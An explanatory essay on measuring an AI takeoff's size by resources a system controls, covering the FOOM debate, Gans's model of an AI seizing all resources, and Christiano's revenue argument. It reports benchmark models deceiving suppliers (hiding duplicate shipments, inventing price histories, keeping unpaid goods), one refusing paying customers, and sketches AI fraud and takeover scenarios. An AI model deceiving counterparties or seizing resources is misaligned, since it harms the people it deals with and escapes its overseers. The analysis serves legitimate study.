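# Measuring the size of an AI takeoff by the resources a self-improving system could control

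## What it means to give a takeoff a size

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from modest to vast capability or impact, driven at least partly by AI's own work on improving AI. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than people at all intellectual work would therefore be better at designing machines, and the machines it designed would be even better at it. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

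Self-improvement here means a loop in which the product of one round of work becomes a tool for the next. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated it with an imaginary firm, UberTool, in a late 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). UberTool finds a set of tools that improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and continues until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Such loops are common and usually end quickly. Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s, partly to build better tools with them. Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s, and the team never came close to displacing any competitors. A takeoff requires a loop much stronger than whatever is slowing it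 down. The extreme case, a very fast and very large takeoff by one self-improving system, is informally called FOOM.

Capability and impact need not take off together. The *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) defines a capability takeoff as the transition from significantly capable AI to billions of systems that can do virtually any cognitive task, and an impact takeoff as the transition from AI that matters to the world to AI that transforms it on the scale of the industrial revolution. Regulation could delay the impact for decades after the capability had arrived. Most resources one might count, such as revenue or wealth, are measures of impact, while computing power and software are closer to measures of capability.

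### Size and speed

Most work on takeoff is about how long it will last. Davidson mostly measured the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. Metrics like this measure the time between two fixed endpoints, which Davidson conceded are "pretty arbitrary". To measure a takeoff's size, we instead fix a period of time and measure how far the system got in it.

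Takeoffs of the same size can differ enormously in speed. Historical estimates that Davidson took from David Roodman's data imply that world output doubled roughly 15 times in the seven thousand years between 5000 BC and 2019, which is growth of about four and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten). An AI company whose revenue grew by the same factor in two years would have had a takeoff of the same size in that unit, at several thousand times the speed. A takeoff can also be fast but small, as when a program triples its own efficiency over a weekend and then stalls.

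IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* asks how big, long and fast an explosion must be to count as one, and notes that Good's idea was more about how the explosion begins. Introducing *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson admitted that earlier work with Daniel Eth had never asked how big. Davidson's new guess was about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into that time. In this guess, "three years of progress" is a size and "one year" is the period in which it happens. The two quantities also affect each other. As Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* explains, very high physical limits would allow more total progress and more time for it to accelerate, so the top speed would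 be higher too.

### The dispute over "FOOM"

The word FOOM refers to both the size and the speed of a takeoff, and a critic on the web forum LessWrong complained that it specified neither. In the post *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?*, the user Mass Driver had defined an AI that goes FOOM as one that improves itself quickly and recursively "so as to influence our world with arbitrarily large strength and subtlety". Another user, JoshuaZ, cited this as a clear enough description. The critic called the terms "uncalibrated" and asked how fast "quickly" was, how big the influence had to be, when the clock starts and stops, and what is supposed to have happened in between. The critic also recalled a conversation in which somebody gave FOOM a probability of 0.001 and then, when questioned, agreed that they had no clear idea which class of events the number covered.

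The defence had some force, because someone can lack a precise definition and still know enough to give a probability. People who disagree about FOOM also expect the world to look different in fifty years, so agreeing on a definition would not settle their disagreement. The reply also offered a more precise test. The system must improve itself until it can easily wipe out humans, humans are no major threat to almost any goal it has, and they are so weak that it gains nothing by bargaining with them. Time is measured from when a general intelligence about as able as a bright human goes online.

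The critic still objected that the test describes how things end but doesn't limit how they began, and seems to have been right. People might have been "just as weak back then", in which case the system could pass without having grown at all, even with a six-week deadline. Starting the clock at human-level general intelligence gives a starting point, but the critic doubted that machine intelligence would ever "suddenly" arise, since people had been using AI for over fifty years and machines already beat humans in many domains. The critic proposed treating FOOM as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no category, and anyone who wants to rank those degrees has to say how they are measuring them.

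A comment under Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* made a similar complaint about speed, arguing that a forecaster who gives no numbers has no grounds for allowing a foom that lasts a day while ruling out one that lasts half a year. Another comment there said that a lower bound on the growth curve might be enough to show that a foom is coming. That may be right, but a lower bound also has to be stated in some unit.

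During the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He defined FOOM as being "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and able to deliver in a short time technology that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of single molecules). This defines FOOM by technological capability, which commenters on the LessWrong post *Size of the smallest recursively self-improving AI* found odd. One asked how FOOM could be a level of capability, since a civilization could reach the same level gradually, and building nanotechnology might be homework in the 29th century. A second commenter offered the charitable reading that Yudkowsky was describing what a FOOM produces.

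The post used the word for an optimization process that optimizes itself in an open-ended way. "Open-ended" excludes cases like a compiler that makes itself faster and then stops improving. This definition describes the mechanism but not its magnitude. One commenter mocked the idea with a three-line Python program that keeps doubling a variable called AI_goodness forever. After forty passes, the variable has grown by twelve orders of magnitude, but nothing in the world has changed. The example is a decent argument for measuring something outside the program, such as money, machines or electricity.

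### The resource count

On 10 December 2008, Hanson took Yudkowsky to be suggesting that a single AI might go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week. He guessed that this meant growth of over twenty orders of magnitude, "or sixty doublings", in total capacity to do things, "something like economic product". He reasoned that the world contains about ten orders of magnitude of humans, so whatever can take it over must be about that much more capable than one human, and that the AI presumably starts out far less capable than a human. About half of the twenty orders therefore come from the assumed starting point.

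Yudkowsky answered that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right, except perhaps at the tail end, once the AI had nanotechnology. In his own sketch, the AI took some number of years to reach a critical point, improved by two to six orders of magnitude between there and nanotechnology, and then improved some more. A day later he added that his argument would still hold if the FOOM lasted two years. Much of the gap between "twenty" and "two to six" could come from where the two of them started and stopped counting, since Yudkowsky's figure covers only a middle stretch, and it is not clear that they were counting the same thing.

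The arithmetic behind Hanson's guess works for any resource. Let R0 be the amount at the start, which is the baseline, and R1 the amount at the end, in the same unit. The resource count (the name is not a standard one) is

M = log10(R1/R0).

Growth from 1 million to 1 billion gives M = 3. One doubling is 0.301 of an order of magnitude, so M/0.301 is the number of doublings. Hanson's twenty orders are therefore about 66 doublings, while sixty doublings are only about 18 orders. Twenty orders is nearly ninety times as much growth as sixty doublings, but the difference hardly matters in so rough a guess. Dividing M by the length of the period gives the average speed in orders of magnitude per year. A system that grows tenfold in one year and a thousandfold in the next has the same M and the same average speed as one that grows a hundredfold in each.

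Counts for successive periods can be added together, which makes them convenient, but they don't show how large the resources are. Growth from $1,000 to $1 million gives the same count of 3 as growth from $1 billion to $1 trillion, though only the second would matter to a national economy. M is undefined if the baseline is zero, as with a system that has not yet sold anything, and it grows without limit as the baseline approaches zero. Someone can therefore usually get a very large M by choosing an early enough starting date.

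The size of a takeoff in orders of magnitude means little without a stated baseline. Suppose a project ends up with $100 trillion. Counted from the day it had $1 million, it has grown by 8 orders of magnitude. If an established company worth $1 trillion runs the same project, and the count starts from the company's worth, the growth is 2 orders of magnitude, even though the outcome is the same. Both baselines are valid. The first measures how far the project has come, and the second measures how much an already powerful company added to what it had.

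Whoever makes the count also has to decide whose resources go into it. The candidates include one running system, the firm that owns it, and all AI systems together, and a firm's bank balance may or may not be something its AI can spend. Then there is the unit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase might correspond to 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. That is 6 orders of magnitude on the headline measure, 3 in the number of copies and 0.6 in thinking speed. (The paper's authors say they put little faith in their specific numbers, and the example needs only the ratios.)

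The window, meaning the dates on which the count starts and stops, matters more for some units than for others. A stock is an amount held at a moment, like wealth or a warehouse of chips. A flow is an amount per unit of time, like revenue, economic output or watts. Measuring a stock requires only a date, but measuring a flow also requires a period, and the choice of period matters in a takeoff. If a company's annual revenue rate grows exponentially from $1 billion to $10 trillion over two years, the company takes in only about $2.1 trillion during the second year, because most of the growth happens near the end. An accountant reporting calendar-year revenue and an analyst quoting the latest annual rate would give figures two thirds of an order of magnitude apart for the same company.

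### The running example

The running example uses an invented AI system and invented figures. The system and the firm that runs it count as one owner of resources. The window is two years, the baseline is the first day, and all flows are rates on the first and last days.

| Quantity | Kind | Start | End | Resource count | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | flow | $1 billion a year | $10 trillion a year | 4 | 13.3 |
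| Market value | stock | $100 billion | $100 trillion | 3 | 10 |
| Power use | flow | 100 megawatts | 100 gigawatts | 3 | 10 |
| Software efficiency | ratio | 1 | 1,000 | 3 | 10 |
| World output | flow | $120 trillion a year | $130 trillion a year | 0.035 | 0.12 |

Computation per watt does not change, so raw computing power rises by 3 orders of magnitude, in proportion to power use. Multiplying that by the software gain gives a rise of 6 orders of magnitude in effective compute, the combined measure of hardware and software progress. Revenue grows by 2 orders of magnitude a year, doubling about every 55 days. Market value falls from a hundred times annual revenue to ten times, so it grows by 3 orders of magnitude while revenue grows by 4.

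World output belongs to everybody, so its row measures the economy around the system rather than the resources the system holds. In the running example, world output grows by about 4% a year, slightly above the recent 3% that Davidson gives. One of Davidson's ways of timing a takeoff starts when world growth reaches 5%, so by that measure the takeoff has not begun, even though revenue has risen ten-thousandfold.

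## When a system counts as controlling a resource

The running example treats the AI system and the firm that runs it as one owner, which keeps the arithmetic simple but leaves open who decides how the money is used. An AI can have no control over the money of a firm that grows ten-thousandfold, or it can direct billions of dollars that belong to someone else.

### Title, command, benefit and the ability to take

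Controlling a resource can mean having legal title to it, having day-to-day command over it, receiving the benefit from it, or being able to take it if one chose. A shopkeeper who owns the shop usually has all four kinds of control. AI systems generally cannot own property, so the amount they control by legal title is zero, while the amounts under the other three meanings can differ by orders of magnitude. Benefit is the hardest meaning to apply to a program. Here, an AI benefits from a resource if the resource is used for the AI's own ends, such as paying for more copies of itself.

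Consider four invented cases:

- A trading program runs a $1 billion fund under a mandate that lets it buy and sell listed shares. A bank holds the shares and pays out only to the investors.
- The managers of a company with $1 billion in assets follow an AI's advice on all ordinary business. They would refuse a strange transfer, but the AI could get about $10 million past them with false invoices.
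- An AI holds $10 million that it obtained by fraud, in an account that nobody has frozen yet.
- A laboratory with $10 billion owns an AI and lets it spend $100 million on computing. The AI also has passwords to accounts holding $1 billion.

The table shows the amount each AI controls and, in brackets, its resource count if it started out controlling $1 million in the same sense. Amounts of zero have no resource count.

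| Case | Title | Command | Benefit | Could take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trading program | 0 | $1 billion (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Adviser to managers | 0 | $1 billion (3) | 0 | $10 million (1) |
| Holder of fraud money | 0 | $10 million (1) | $10 million (1) | $10 million (1) |
| Laboratory's AI | 0 | $100 million (2) | 0 | $1 billion (3) |

The trading program ties for first when we rank systems by the resources they command, but comes last when we rank them by their ability to take resources. We don't count the laboratory's $10 billion under any measure, because the AI belongs to the laboratory and does not own it. We would count the money only if we treated the two as one owner.

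The adviser's $1 billion is the least certain figure. If the managers follow the AI's advice only when it matches what they already wanted to do, the AI controls none of that money. We would need to know whether they also follow advice they disagree with.

The choice of meaning affects the count only if the system's share changes during the window. If a system controls a fraction f0 of some resource at the start and f1 at the end, its count is

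M + log10(f1/f0),

where M is the count for the whole resource. In the running example, revenue grows from $1 billion to $10 trillion a year, so M = 4. Suppose the system decides how to spend 1% of the revenue on the first day and all of it on the last. Its command then grows from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, a count of 6. The two extra orders come from people handing over decisions.

Such a shift can happen without any growth. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) starts from the economic idea that contracts cannot foresee everything, so an asset's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. In one example, a café chain's local manager knows the neighbourhood's tastes. As long as the manager can't pass that knowledge on, the business does better if the manager owns the ovens. AI can turn such knowledge into data that headquarters can use. Central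 ownership is then certain to be more efficient if λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters runs all the assets together, and α is the share of that effort's productivity that a manager could achieve alone. If α is one half, λ must exceed 2.5 to meet this condition. If headquarters goes from deciding a tenth of the chain's spending to deciding all of it, the spending it controls grows by one order of magnitude while the chain stays the same size.

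A shop in San Francisco shows how hard it can be to say who controls a resource. Andon Labs, a startup that gives AI agents businesses to run, signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, but the lab formally employs them. When one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. The lab told Luna to look up the policy and reconsider. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

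Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, told Fortune (2026) that AI agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. A clerk at the shop gave a different account in IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The clerk said it felt almost as if the person at the counter ran the shop, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". The clerk sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room because doing so would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna clearly has some control, mostly over stock and prices, but it would be wrong to count the whole $100,000 as under its control.

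### What a system could control

How much a system could control depends on what we assume about everybody else. If the laboratory's AI tries to move the $1 billion, it may have all the money within a minute if nobody is watching, but nothing a week later if the bank notices and reverses the transfers. A usable estimate therefore requires assumptions about how long the system has, how hard people resist and what rivals are doing. For example, one could try to estimate the most it could take and keep for a month, against today's banks and police, with no other AI competing. The LessWrong test for FOOM, that a system could easily wipe out humans, also concerns potential control, with people presumably resisting as hard as they can.

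Experiments with simulated vending machines show on a small scale how much these assumptions matter. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money from a vending machine. It finds suppliers online and orders by email, and its score is its bank balance at the end. In a second version, several models run competing machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three models in both versions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 against the other two. Grok 4.7 fell from $10,537 to $7,930, and Claude Opus 5.5 from $9,235 to $8,094. Competition thus reduced the models' final balances by 12% to 27%, which is less than 0.15 orders of magnitude.

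Human resistance can matter far more. In 2025 Anthropic had a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run vending machines. In the second phase, described in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic used newer models, always showed Claudius what its stock had cost, and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, which Anthropic conceded was partly because employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

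Reporters at the Wall Street Journal got a similar kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism reports that the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. In the improved shop, a member of staff still persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a colleague had won a vote, and Claudius announced the colleague as the company's new chief executive. If customers can talk an agent into nearly anything, they have much of the control over its resources. Claudius was also given no way to pay for anything itself, so that a person would check every purchase.

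### Making resources and taking them

A system's resource count rises by the same amount whether it builds a $10 million factory or steals one. Building the factory adds to the world's total resources, while stealing it transfers existing resources and may destroy some of them. Legal ownership doesn't show whether the system added to the total, because a firm can lawfully gain wealth at another's expense. To find out, one has to compare the world's total with what it would have been without the system.

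Some of the gains in Vending-Bench came from dishonest dealing. In the runs that Andon Labs described, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use on suppliers. None of this lowered their scores, because the benchmark counts only the money in the account.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) presents an economic model of a system that gets all its resources by taking them. It adapts the "jungle economy" of the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which a stronger agent can seize everything from a weaker one. Humans have strengths from 0 to 1, and one AI starts with no resources. If the AI is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources, it ends up with everything. Strength alone is not enough, because an AI that makes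 paperclips from metal has no reason to seize forests until it learns to make paperclips from wood.

Gans then let the AI buy its strength. Let F(y) be the total held by all humans weaker than y, f(y) the amount held by humans at exactly that strength, and c(y) the cost of reaching it. The AI picks the y that maximises what it has left over,

F(y) − c(y).

The system takes everything if f(y) is greater than the marginal cost c′(y) at every strength, so that each extra bit of power is worth more than it takes to gain. Gans gave a second sufficient condition, which is that the gap between f and c′ never widens as strength rises and f is still larger at maximum strength. Any case that meets this condition also meets the first.

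For example, if 100 units of resources are spread evenly over the humans, so that f(y) = 100, and reaching strength y takes 40y² units, the marginal cost is 80y. This never reaches 100, so the AI takes all 100 units, spends 40 on strength and keeps 60. If reaching strength y takes 80y² units instead, the marginal cost passes 100 at y = 0.625. The AI stops there, having taken 62.5 units and spent half of them on strength, and leaves the strongest three eighths of humans alone. The AI must also use what it has taken from weaker people to build the strength to rob stronger ones. Since it begins with nothing, the first step must require no resources.

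These results describe potential control under assumptions that are generous to the AI. People in Gans's model cannot band together, the AI uses up no resources when it exercises power it has already acquired, and there is no rival AI. The model also leaves out time, except in the pay-as-you-go condition. It gives conditions for a complete takeover, but it can't be used to estimate how many orders of magnitude a system would gain in a year.

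Gans's main argument is that a self-improving AI may choose not to seize resources. Gans assumes that the AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. That specialist would have different goals and would soon be stronger than the AI that made it, so it could seize that AI's resources too. A paperclip-making AI that understood this would never switch on the specialist, for the same reason that people worry about switching on the paperclip-maker. The AI could still use research AIs, which cannot seize anything. It would get all its resources through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that humans could not end up worse off.

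Gans considered whether a superintelligent AI could write a better goal for its specialist, such as "fetch resources, hand them over and stop". But a specialist that was never quite certain it had finished would have a reason to keep accumulating power, so the conflict would return. The assumption that an AI needs specialists to become more powerful is the more serious difficulty. If one AI can become more powerful while keeping its original goals, it has no specialist to fear and a complete takeover is possible again. Gans left that question open and did not intend the argument to encourage complacency.

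The vending models' behaviour also counts somewhat against the assumption. Nobody built them to specialise in appropriation, but they deceived suppliers in the course of ordinary business. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the sums were tiny and the suppliers were simulated. Voluntary trade can also harm third parties. An AI that bought most of a region's electricity at the market price would raise its neighbours' bills without stealing anything.

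### Starting budgets and results

Resources can be the result of a system's capability or an input to it. A mediocre trading program with a rich owner controls more money than a brilliant one with $500. To compare the programs themselves, we would give them the same starting budget and time and see how much each ends up with. The result may hold only for budgets of about that size, since a vending machine that turns $500 into $15,000 couldn't be scaled up to use $1 billion.

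Vending-Bench 2 works this way. In September 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, turned its starting $500 into an average of $15,515, a resource count of 1.49. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, a resource count of 2.10. But when Petersson spoke to Fortune about the lab's real vending machine, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better".

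The input includes the cost of the model's tokens (word fragments) as well as the $500 in starting cash. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a run, and Andon Labs reports their cost separately. At an assumed $10 per million, 80 million tokens would cost $800. If we add that to the $500, GPT-6 Astra's count falls from 1.49 to about 1.08.

When AI agents have managed real money, their cash balances have fallen. At a Stockholm café, the balance of an agent called Mona fell from 300,000 kronor to 18,486 in under three months, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Luna's fell from $100,000 to $60,000 in about five months, according to SFGate, as quoted by Slashdot. These figures exclude the value of stock and fittings.

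The most systematic test so far is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for each business. All fifteen lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

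| Test | Money and period | Start | End | Resource count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra | simulated, one year | $500 | $15,515 | 1.49 |
| Million-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra | real, 77 hours | $1,000 | $911 | −0.04 |
| Million-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 | real, 77 hours | $1,000 | $797 | −0.10 |
| Million-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon | real, 77 hours | $1,000 | $744 | −0.13 |
| San Francisco shop | real, about five months | $100,000 | $60,000 | −0.22 |
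| Stockholm café | real, under three months | 300,000 kronor | 18,486 kronor | −1.21 |

Three days is too short to judge a business, and most new shops run by people also lose money at first. But the simulated results are a poor guide to the real ones. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the model recognised the test, suspected that its trading partners were fake and placed only small orders. With real customers it made 11 of the 12 sales, chiefly energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but lost more than it earned because it spent heavily on advertising.

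GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, because all fifteen businesses ended with less than the $1,000 they started with. Faisal reports that it spent little on advertising and turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor it could have served in time.

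## AI revenue on a logarithmic scale

OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about four times as much revenue each second as Andon Labs' fifteen AI-run businesses did in three days. In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using the revenue of such companies to measure a disagreement about takeoff.

Christiano thought most people in AI safety agree that growth will eventually be explosive but disagree about how much AI will do before then. His measure was AI's yearly economic impact before it becomes powerful enough to double world output every year, and he mostly used revenue to estimate that impact.

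People who expect a slow takeoff think that AI will be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by that point, because engineers can usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one, and a somewhat worse artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work) would have almost as much impact. "Slow" here means that AI has a large impact early, and the takeoff could still be over in a few years. People who expect a fast takeoff, as Yudkowsky does, think the figure will be smaller. Christiano did not know how much smaller, so he assigned them a range from $10 million, for something like ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just below the slow-takeoff estimate.

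### How revenue becomes evidence

Suppose AI's revenue has reached R dollars a year and explosive growth has not begun. On the slow view, this was certain to happen for any R up to $10 trillion. On the fast view, with belief spread evenly over the six orders of magnitude from 10^7 to 10^13, its probability was the fraction of the range that lies above R. Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the odds between two views by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what we then observed. The odds therefore shift towards the slow view by a factor of

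6 / (13 − log10 R).

Revenue of $1 billion covers two of the six orders of magnitude. Under the fast view, the probability of revenue reaching that level was 2/3, so reaching it multiplies the odds on the slow view by 3/2. Revenue of $100 billion covers four orders, and the total factor is 3. Someone who began with even odds would move to 60% on the slow view at $1 billion and 75% at $100 billion. Someone who began with 10% on the slow view would be at 25% at $100 billion.

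Christiano later offered to move the top of the range to $100 trillion, to be more generous to the fast view. This spreads the same belief over seven orders, so each of them counts for less:

| AI revenue a year, with no explosive growth yet | Factor for the slow view, top at $10 trillion | Factor for the slow view, top at $100 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 3/2 = 1.5 | 7/5 = 1.4 |
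| $100 billion | 3 | 7/3 = 2.3 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 7/2 = 3.5 |
| $10 trillion | fast view ruled out | 7 |

If the upper limit is $10 trillion, the first order of magnitude of revenue growth shifts the odds against the fast view by a factor of only 6/5. The fifth doubles those odds, and the sixth reduces the fast view's probability to zero. The sudden drop to zero results from the sharp upper limit, which nobody on the fast side had chosen.

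Until a takeoff happens, this evidence can only favour the slow view. Christiano accepted this and thought it unavoidable. If Alice thinks the world will end at noon and Bob thinks it will end at some random time before noon, Bob's view becomes less likely with every minute the world survives. A takeoff when AI revenue was $10 billion would have settled the matter in favour of the fast view. A commenter added that the absence of a takeoff so far also favours the view that AGI is impossible, which the calculation leaves out.

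Christiano guessed that large general AI systems would earn around $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion within another two or three years, if not sooner. He was about right. *An update on AI's most important number*, by You and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026.

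### The tritium objection

One respondent rejected the even spread of belief that the calculation starts from. In the respondent's view, large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were not an early form of AGI but some other kind of software, and nobody can predict how well other software will sell from a belief about what happens once AGI exists. The respondent argued that Christiano had treated the lack of a prediction as a prediction that every order of magnitude was equally likely.

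The respondent compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which does not determine the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Nor does the law imply that the probability is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe. A physicist who believes the law would estimate the half-life from other parts of nuclear physics, and an error in that estimate would not be evidence against conservation of energy. The respondent would likewise forecast AI revenue from what current systems can do and how large their markets are, and objected to Christiano's supplying a forecast on their behalf.

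The respondent also thought it had always been easy to predict that AI would reach its first billion dollars in revenue. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using poor but free machine translation in the 1990s. Christiano's view thus implied an obvious prediction, that AI revenue would pass $1 billion a year, and a controversial one, that it would pass $100 trillion. Being right about the first should add little confidence in the second.

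Christiano replied that if other software transforms the world before AGI arrives, that is a slow takeoff. Anyone who expects a fast one must therefore believe that revenue from other software will stay below some level, perhaps $10 trillion a year. They can choose a lower limit, but when revenue reaches it, that will be evidence against their view. He asked what principle would make $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible. He also did not think the early successes had been obvious in advance, because it was unclear that training a program to imitate human writing would produce one that could handle customer support or help software engineers.

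The respondent suggested that AI short of AGI might be about as important as the internet, the car or the printing press, and then level off. Christiano was asking for this kind of ceiling, though the respondent did not put a number on it.

The comparison with tritium seems to fail here, because a high enough revenue before AGI would contradict a fast takeoff, whereas no half-life would contradict conservation of energy. The respondent still has a good case against the even spread, and the choice of spread matters a lot. Someone who had always expected ordinary AI to level off between $1 trillion and $10 trillion would learn nothing from revenue of $100 billion. If they had put half their belief in that range and spread the other half evenly over the five lower orders of magnitude, revenue of $100 billion would rule out outcomes that held 40% of their total belief, and the factor would be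 1/0.6, or about 1.7 instead of 3.

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky similarly, arguing that if there are two kinds of cognitive work and only one scales up into general intelligence, high revenue shows that the weaker kind sells better than expected, but not that the two are the same. The commenter put the evidence at about two bits, a factor of four, and thought someone confident in a fast takeoff could accept that and remain fairly confident. Christiano replied that a factor of two is about as much evidence as one normally gets in messy subjects, and that ten of them take a person from 99.9% to 50%, so nobody can keep ignoring a couple every few years. He wanted a description of the tasks that the weaker kind could never do.

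### What revenue counts and misses

Total revenue depends on how the work is divided among firms. Suppose a chip maker sells chips to a cloud company for $40, the cloud company sells computing to an AI laboratory for $60, the laboratory sells its model to an app maker for $100, and the app maker charges its users $130. The four firms have a combined revenue of $330. If they merged, their revenue would be $130, which is 0.4 orders of magnitude lower, although the same people would be doing the same work.

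Value added avoids this problem. It is a firm's revenue minus what the firm buys from other firms to produce its goods. In the example, the firms' value added is $40, $20, $40 and $30, a total of $130 whether or not they merge. National accountants sum value added to get a country's output, so comparing AI revenue with world output exaggerates AI's share. A laboratory that spends half its revenue on computing from other companies adds at most half its revenue to output.

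Christiano thought cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue, especially if large technology companies mostly reinvest what their AI produces. A laboratory that uses its best model only for its own research earns no revenue from it, but still pays for the chips and electricity. Hanson's UberTool, which kept its improvements to itself, would have looked small by revenue until it was ready to enter other industries.

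The best recent figures for comparing revenue with operating expenses come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 2 November before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the three months to the end of September. These figures are nearly equal on a logarithmic scale. Profit would not work as a measure here, because negative numbers have no logarithm and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

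Cost is also a flawed measure of impact. The $17.5 billion includes part or all of $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, which have little to do with how much AI anyone used. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If the customers did not come, the company's costs would still rise, and a measure based on cost would count spending on idle machines as impact.

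Neither measure includes what people gain from AI beyond what they pay for it, and revenue leaves out free use. Prices can also fall while AI becomes more useful. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, even as customers used its models more. A tenfold price cut would lower revenue by an order of magnitude if usage stayed the same. Conversely, if AI could do nearly every job but there were too few chips to run it, sellers could charge close to the full value of the work, and revenue would rise sharply without any improvement in the models.

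Using the scale also requires deciding which software to count. Christiano wanted to count systems whose economic value more than doubles when their computing power doubles, but he admitted that this cutoff was debatable.

### Where revenue stood in late 2026

AI companies usually publish a "run rate" instead of the revenue they have received. A run rate projects current revenue over a year, typically by multiplying the latest month by twelve (Willison, 2026). According to documents seen by Fortune (2026), Anthropic took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of about $19 billion a year. On 6 April it announced a run rate of more than $30 billion. The two figures differ by about 0.2 orders of magnitude, but both can be right for a company growing this quickly.

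Comparing companies' revenue is harder because they count some sales differently. You and Bye point out that when a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part the platform passes on. If the platform kept a fifth, a $100 sale would add $100 to Anthropic's revenue and $80 to OpenAI's.

OpenAI's own figures have also caused confusion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the company's annualized revenue at $50 billion, which implies that earlier reports had put it at about $70 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives a quarterly figure equivalent to only $40 billion a year. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI combines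 its income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

The table places these figures on Christiano's scale, counting upwards from $10 million. The quarterly figures are multiplied by four.

| Revenue | Dollars a year | Orders above $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, third quarter | $40 billion | 3.6 |
| OpenAI, annualized, end of November | $50 billion | 3.7 |
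| Anthropic, third quarter | $68 billion | 3.8 |
| Both companies, third quarter | $108 billion | 4.0 |
| All generative AI, August estimate | nearly $200 billion | 4.3 |

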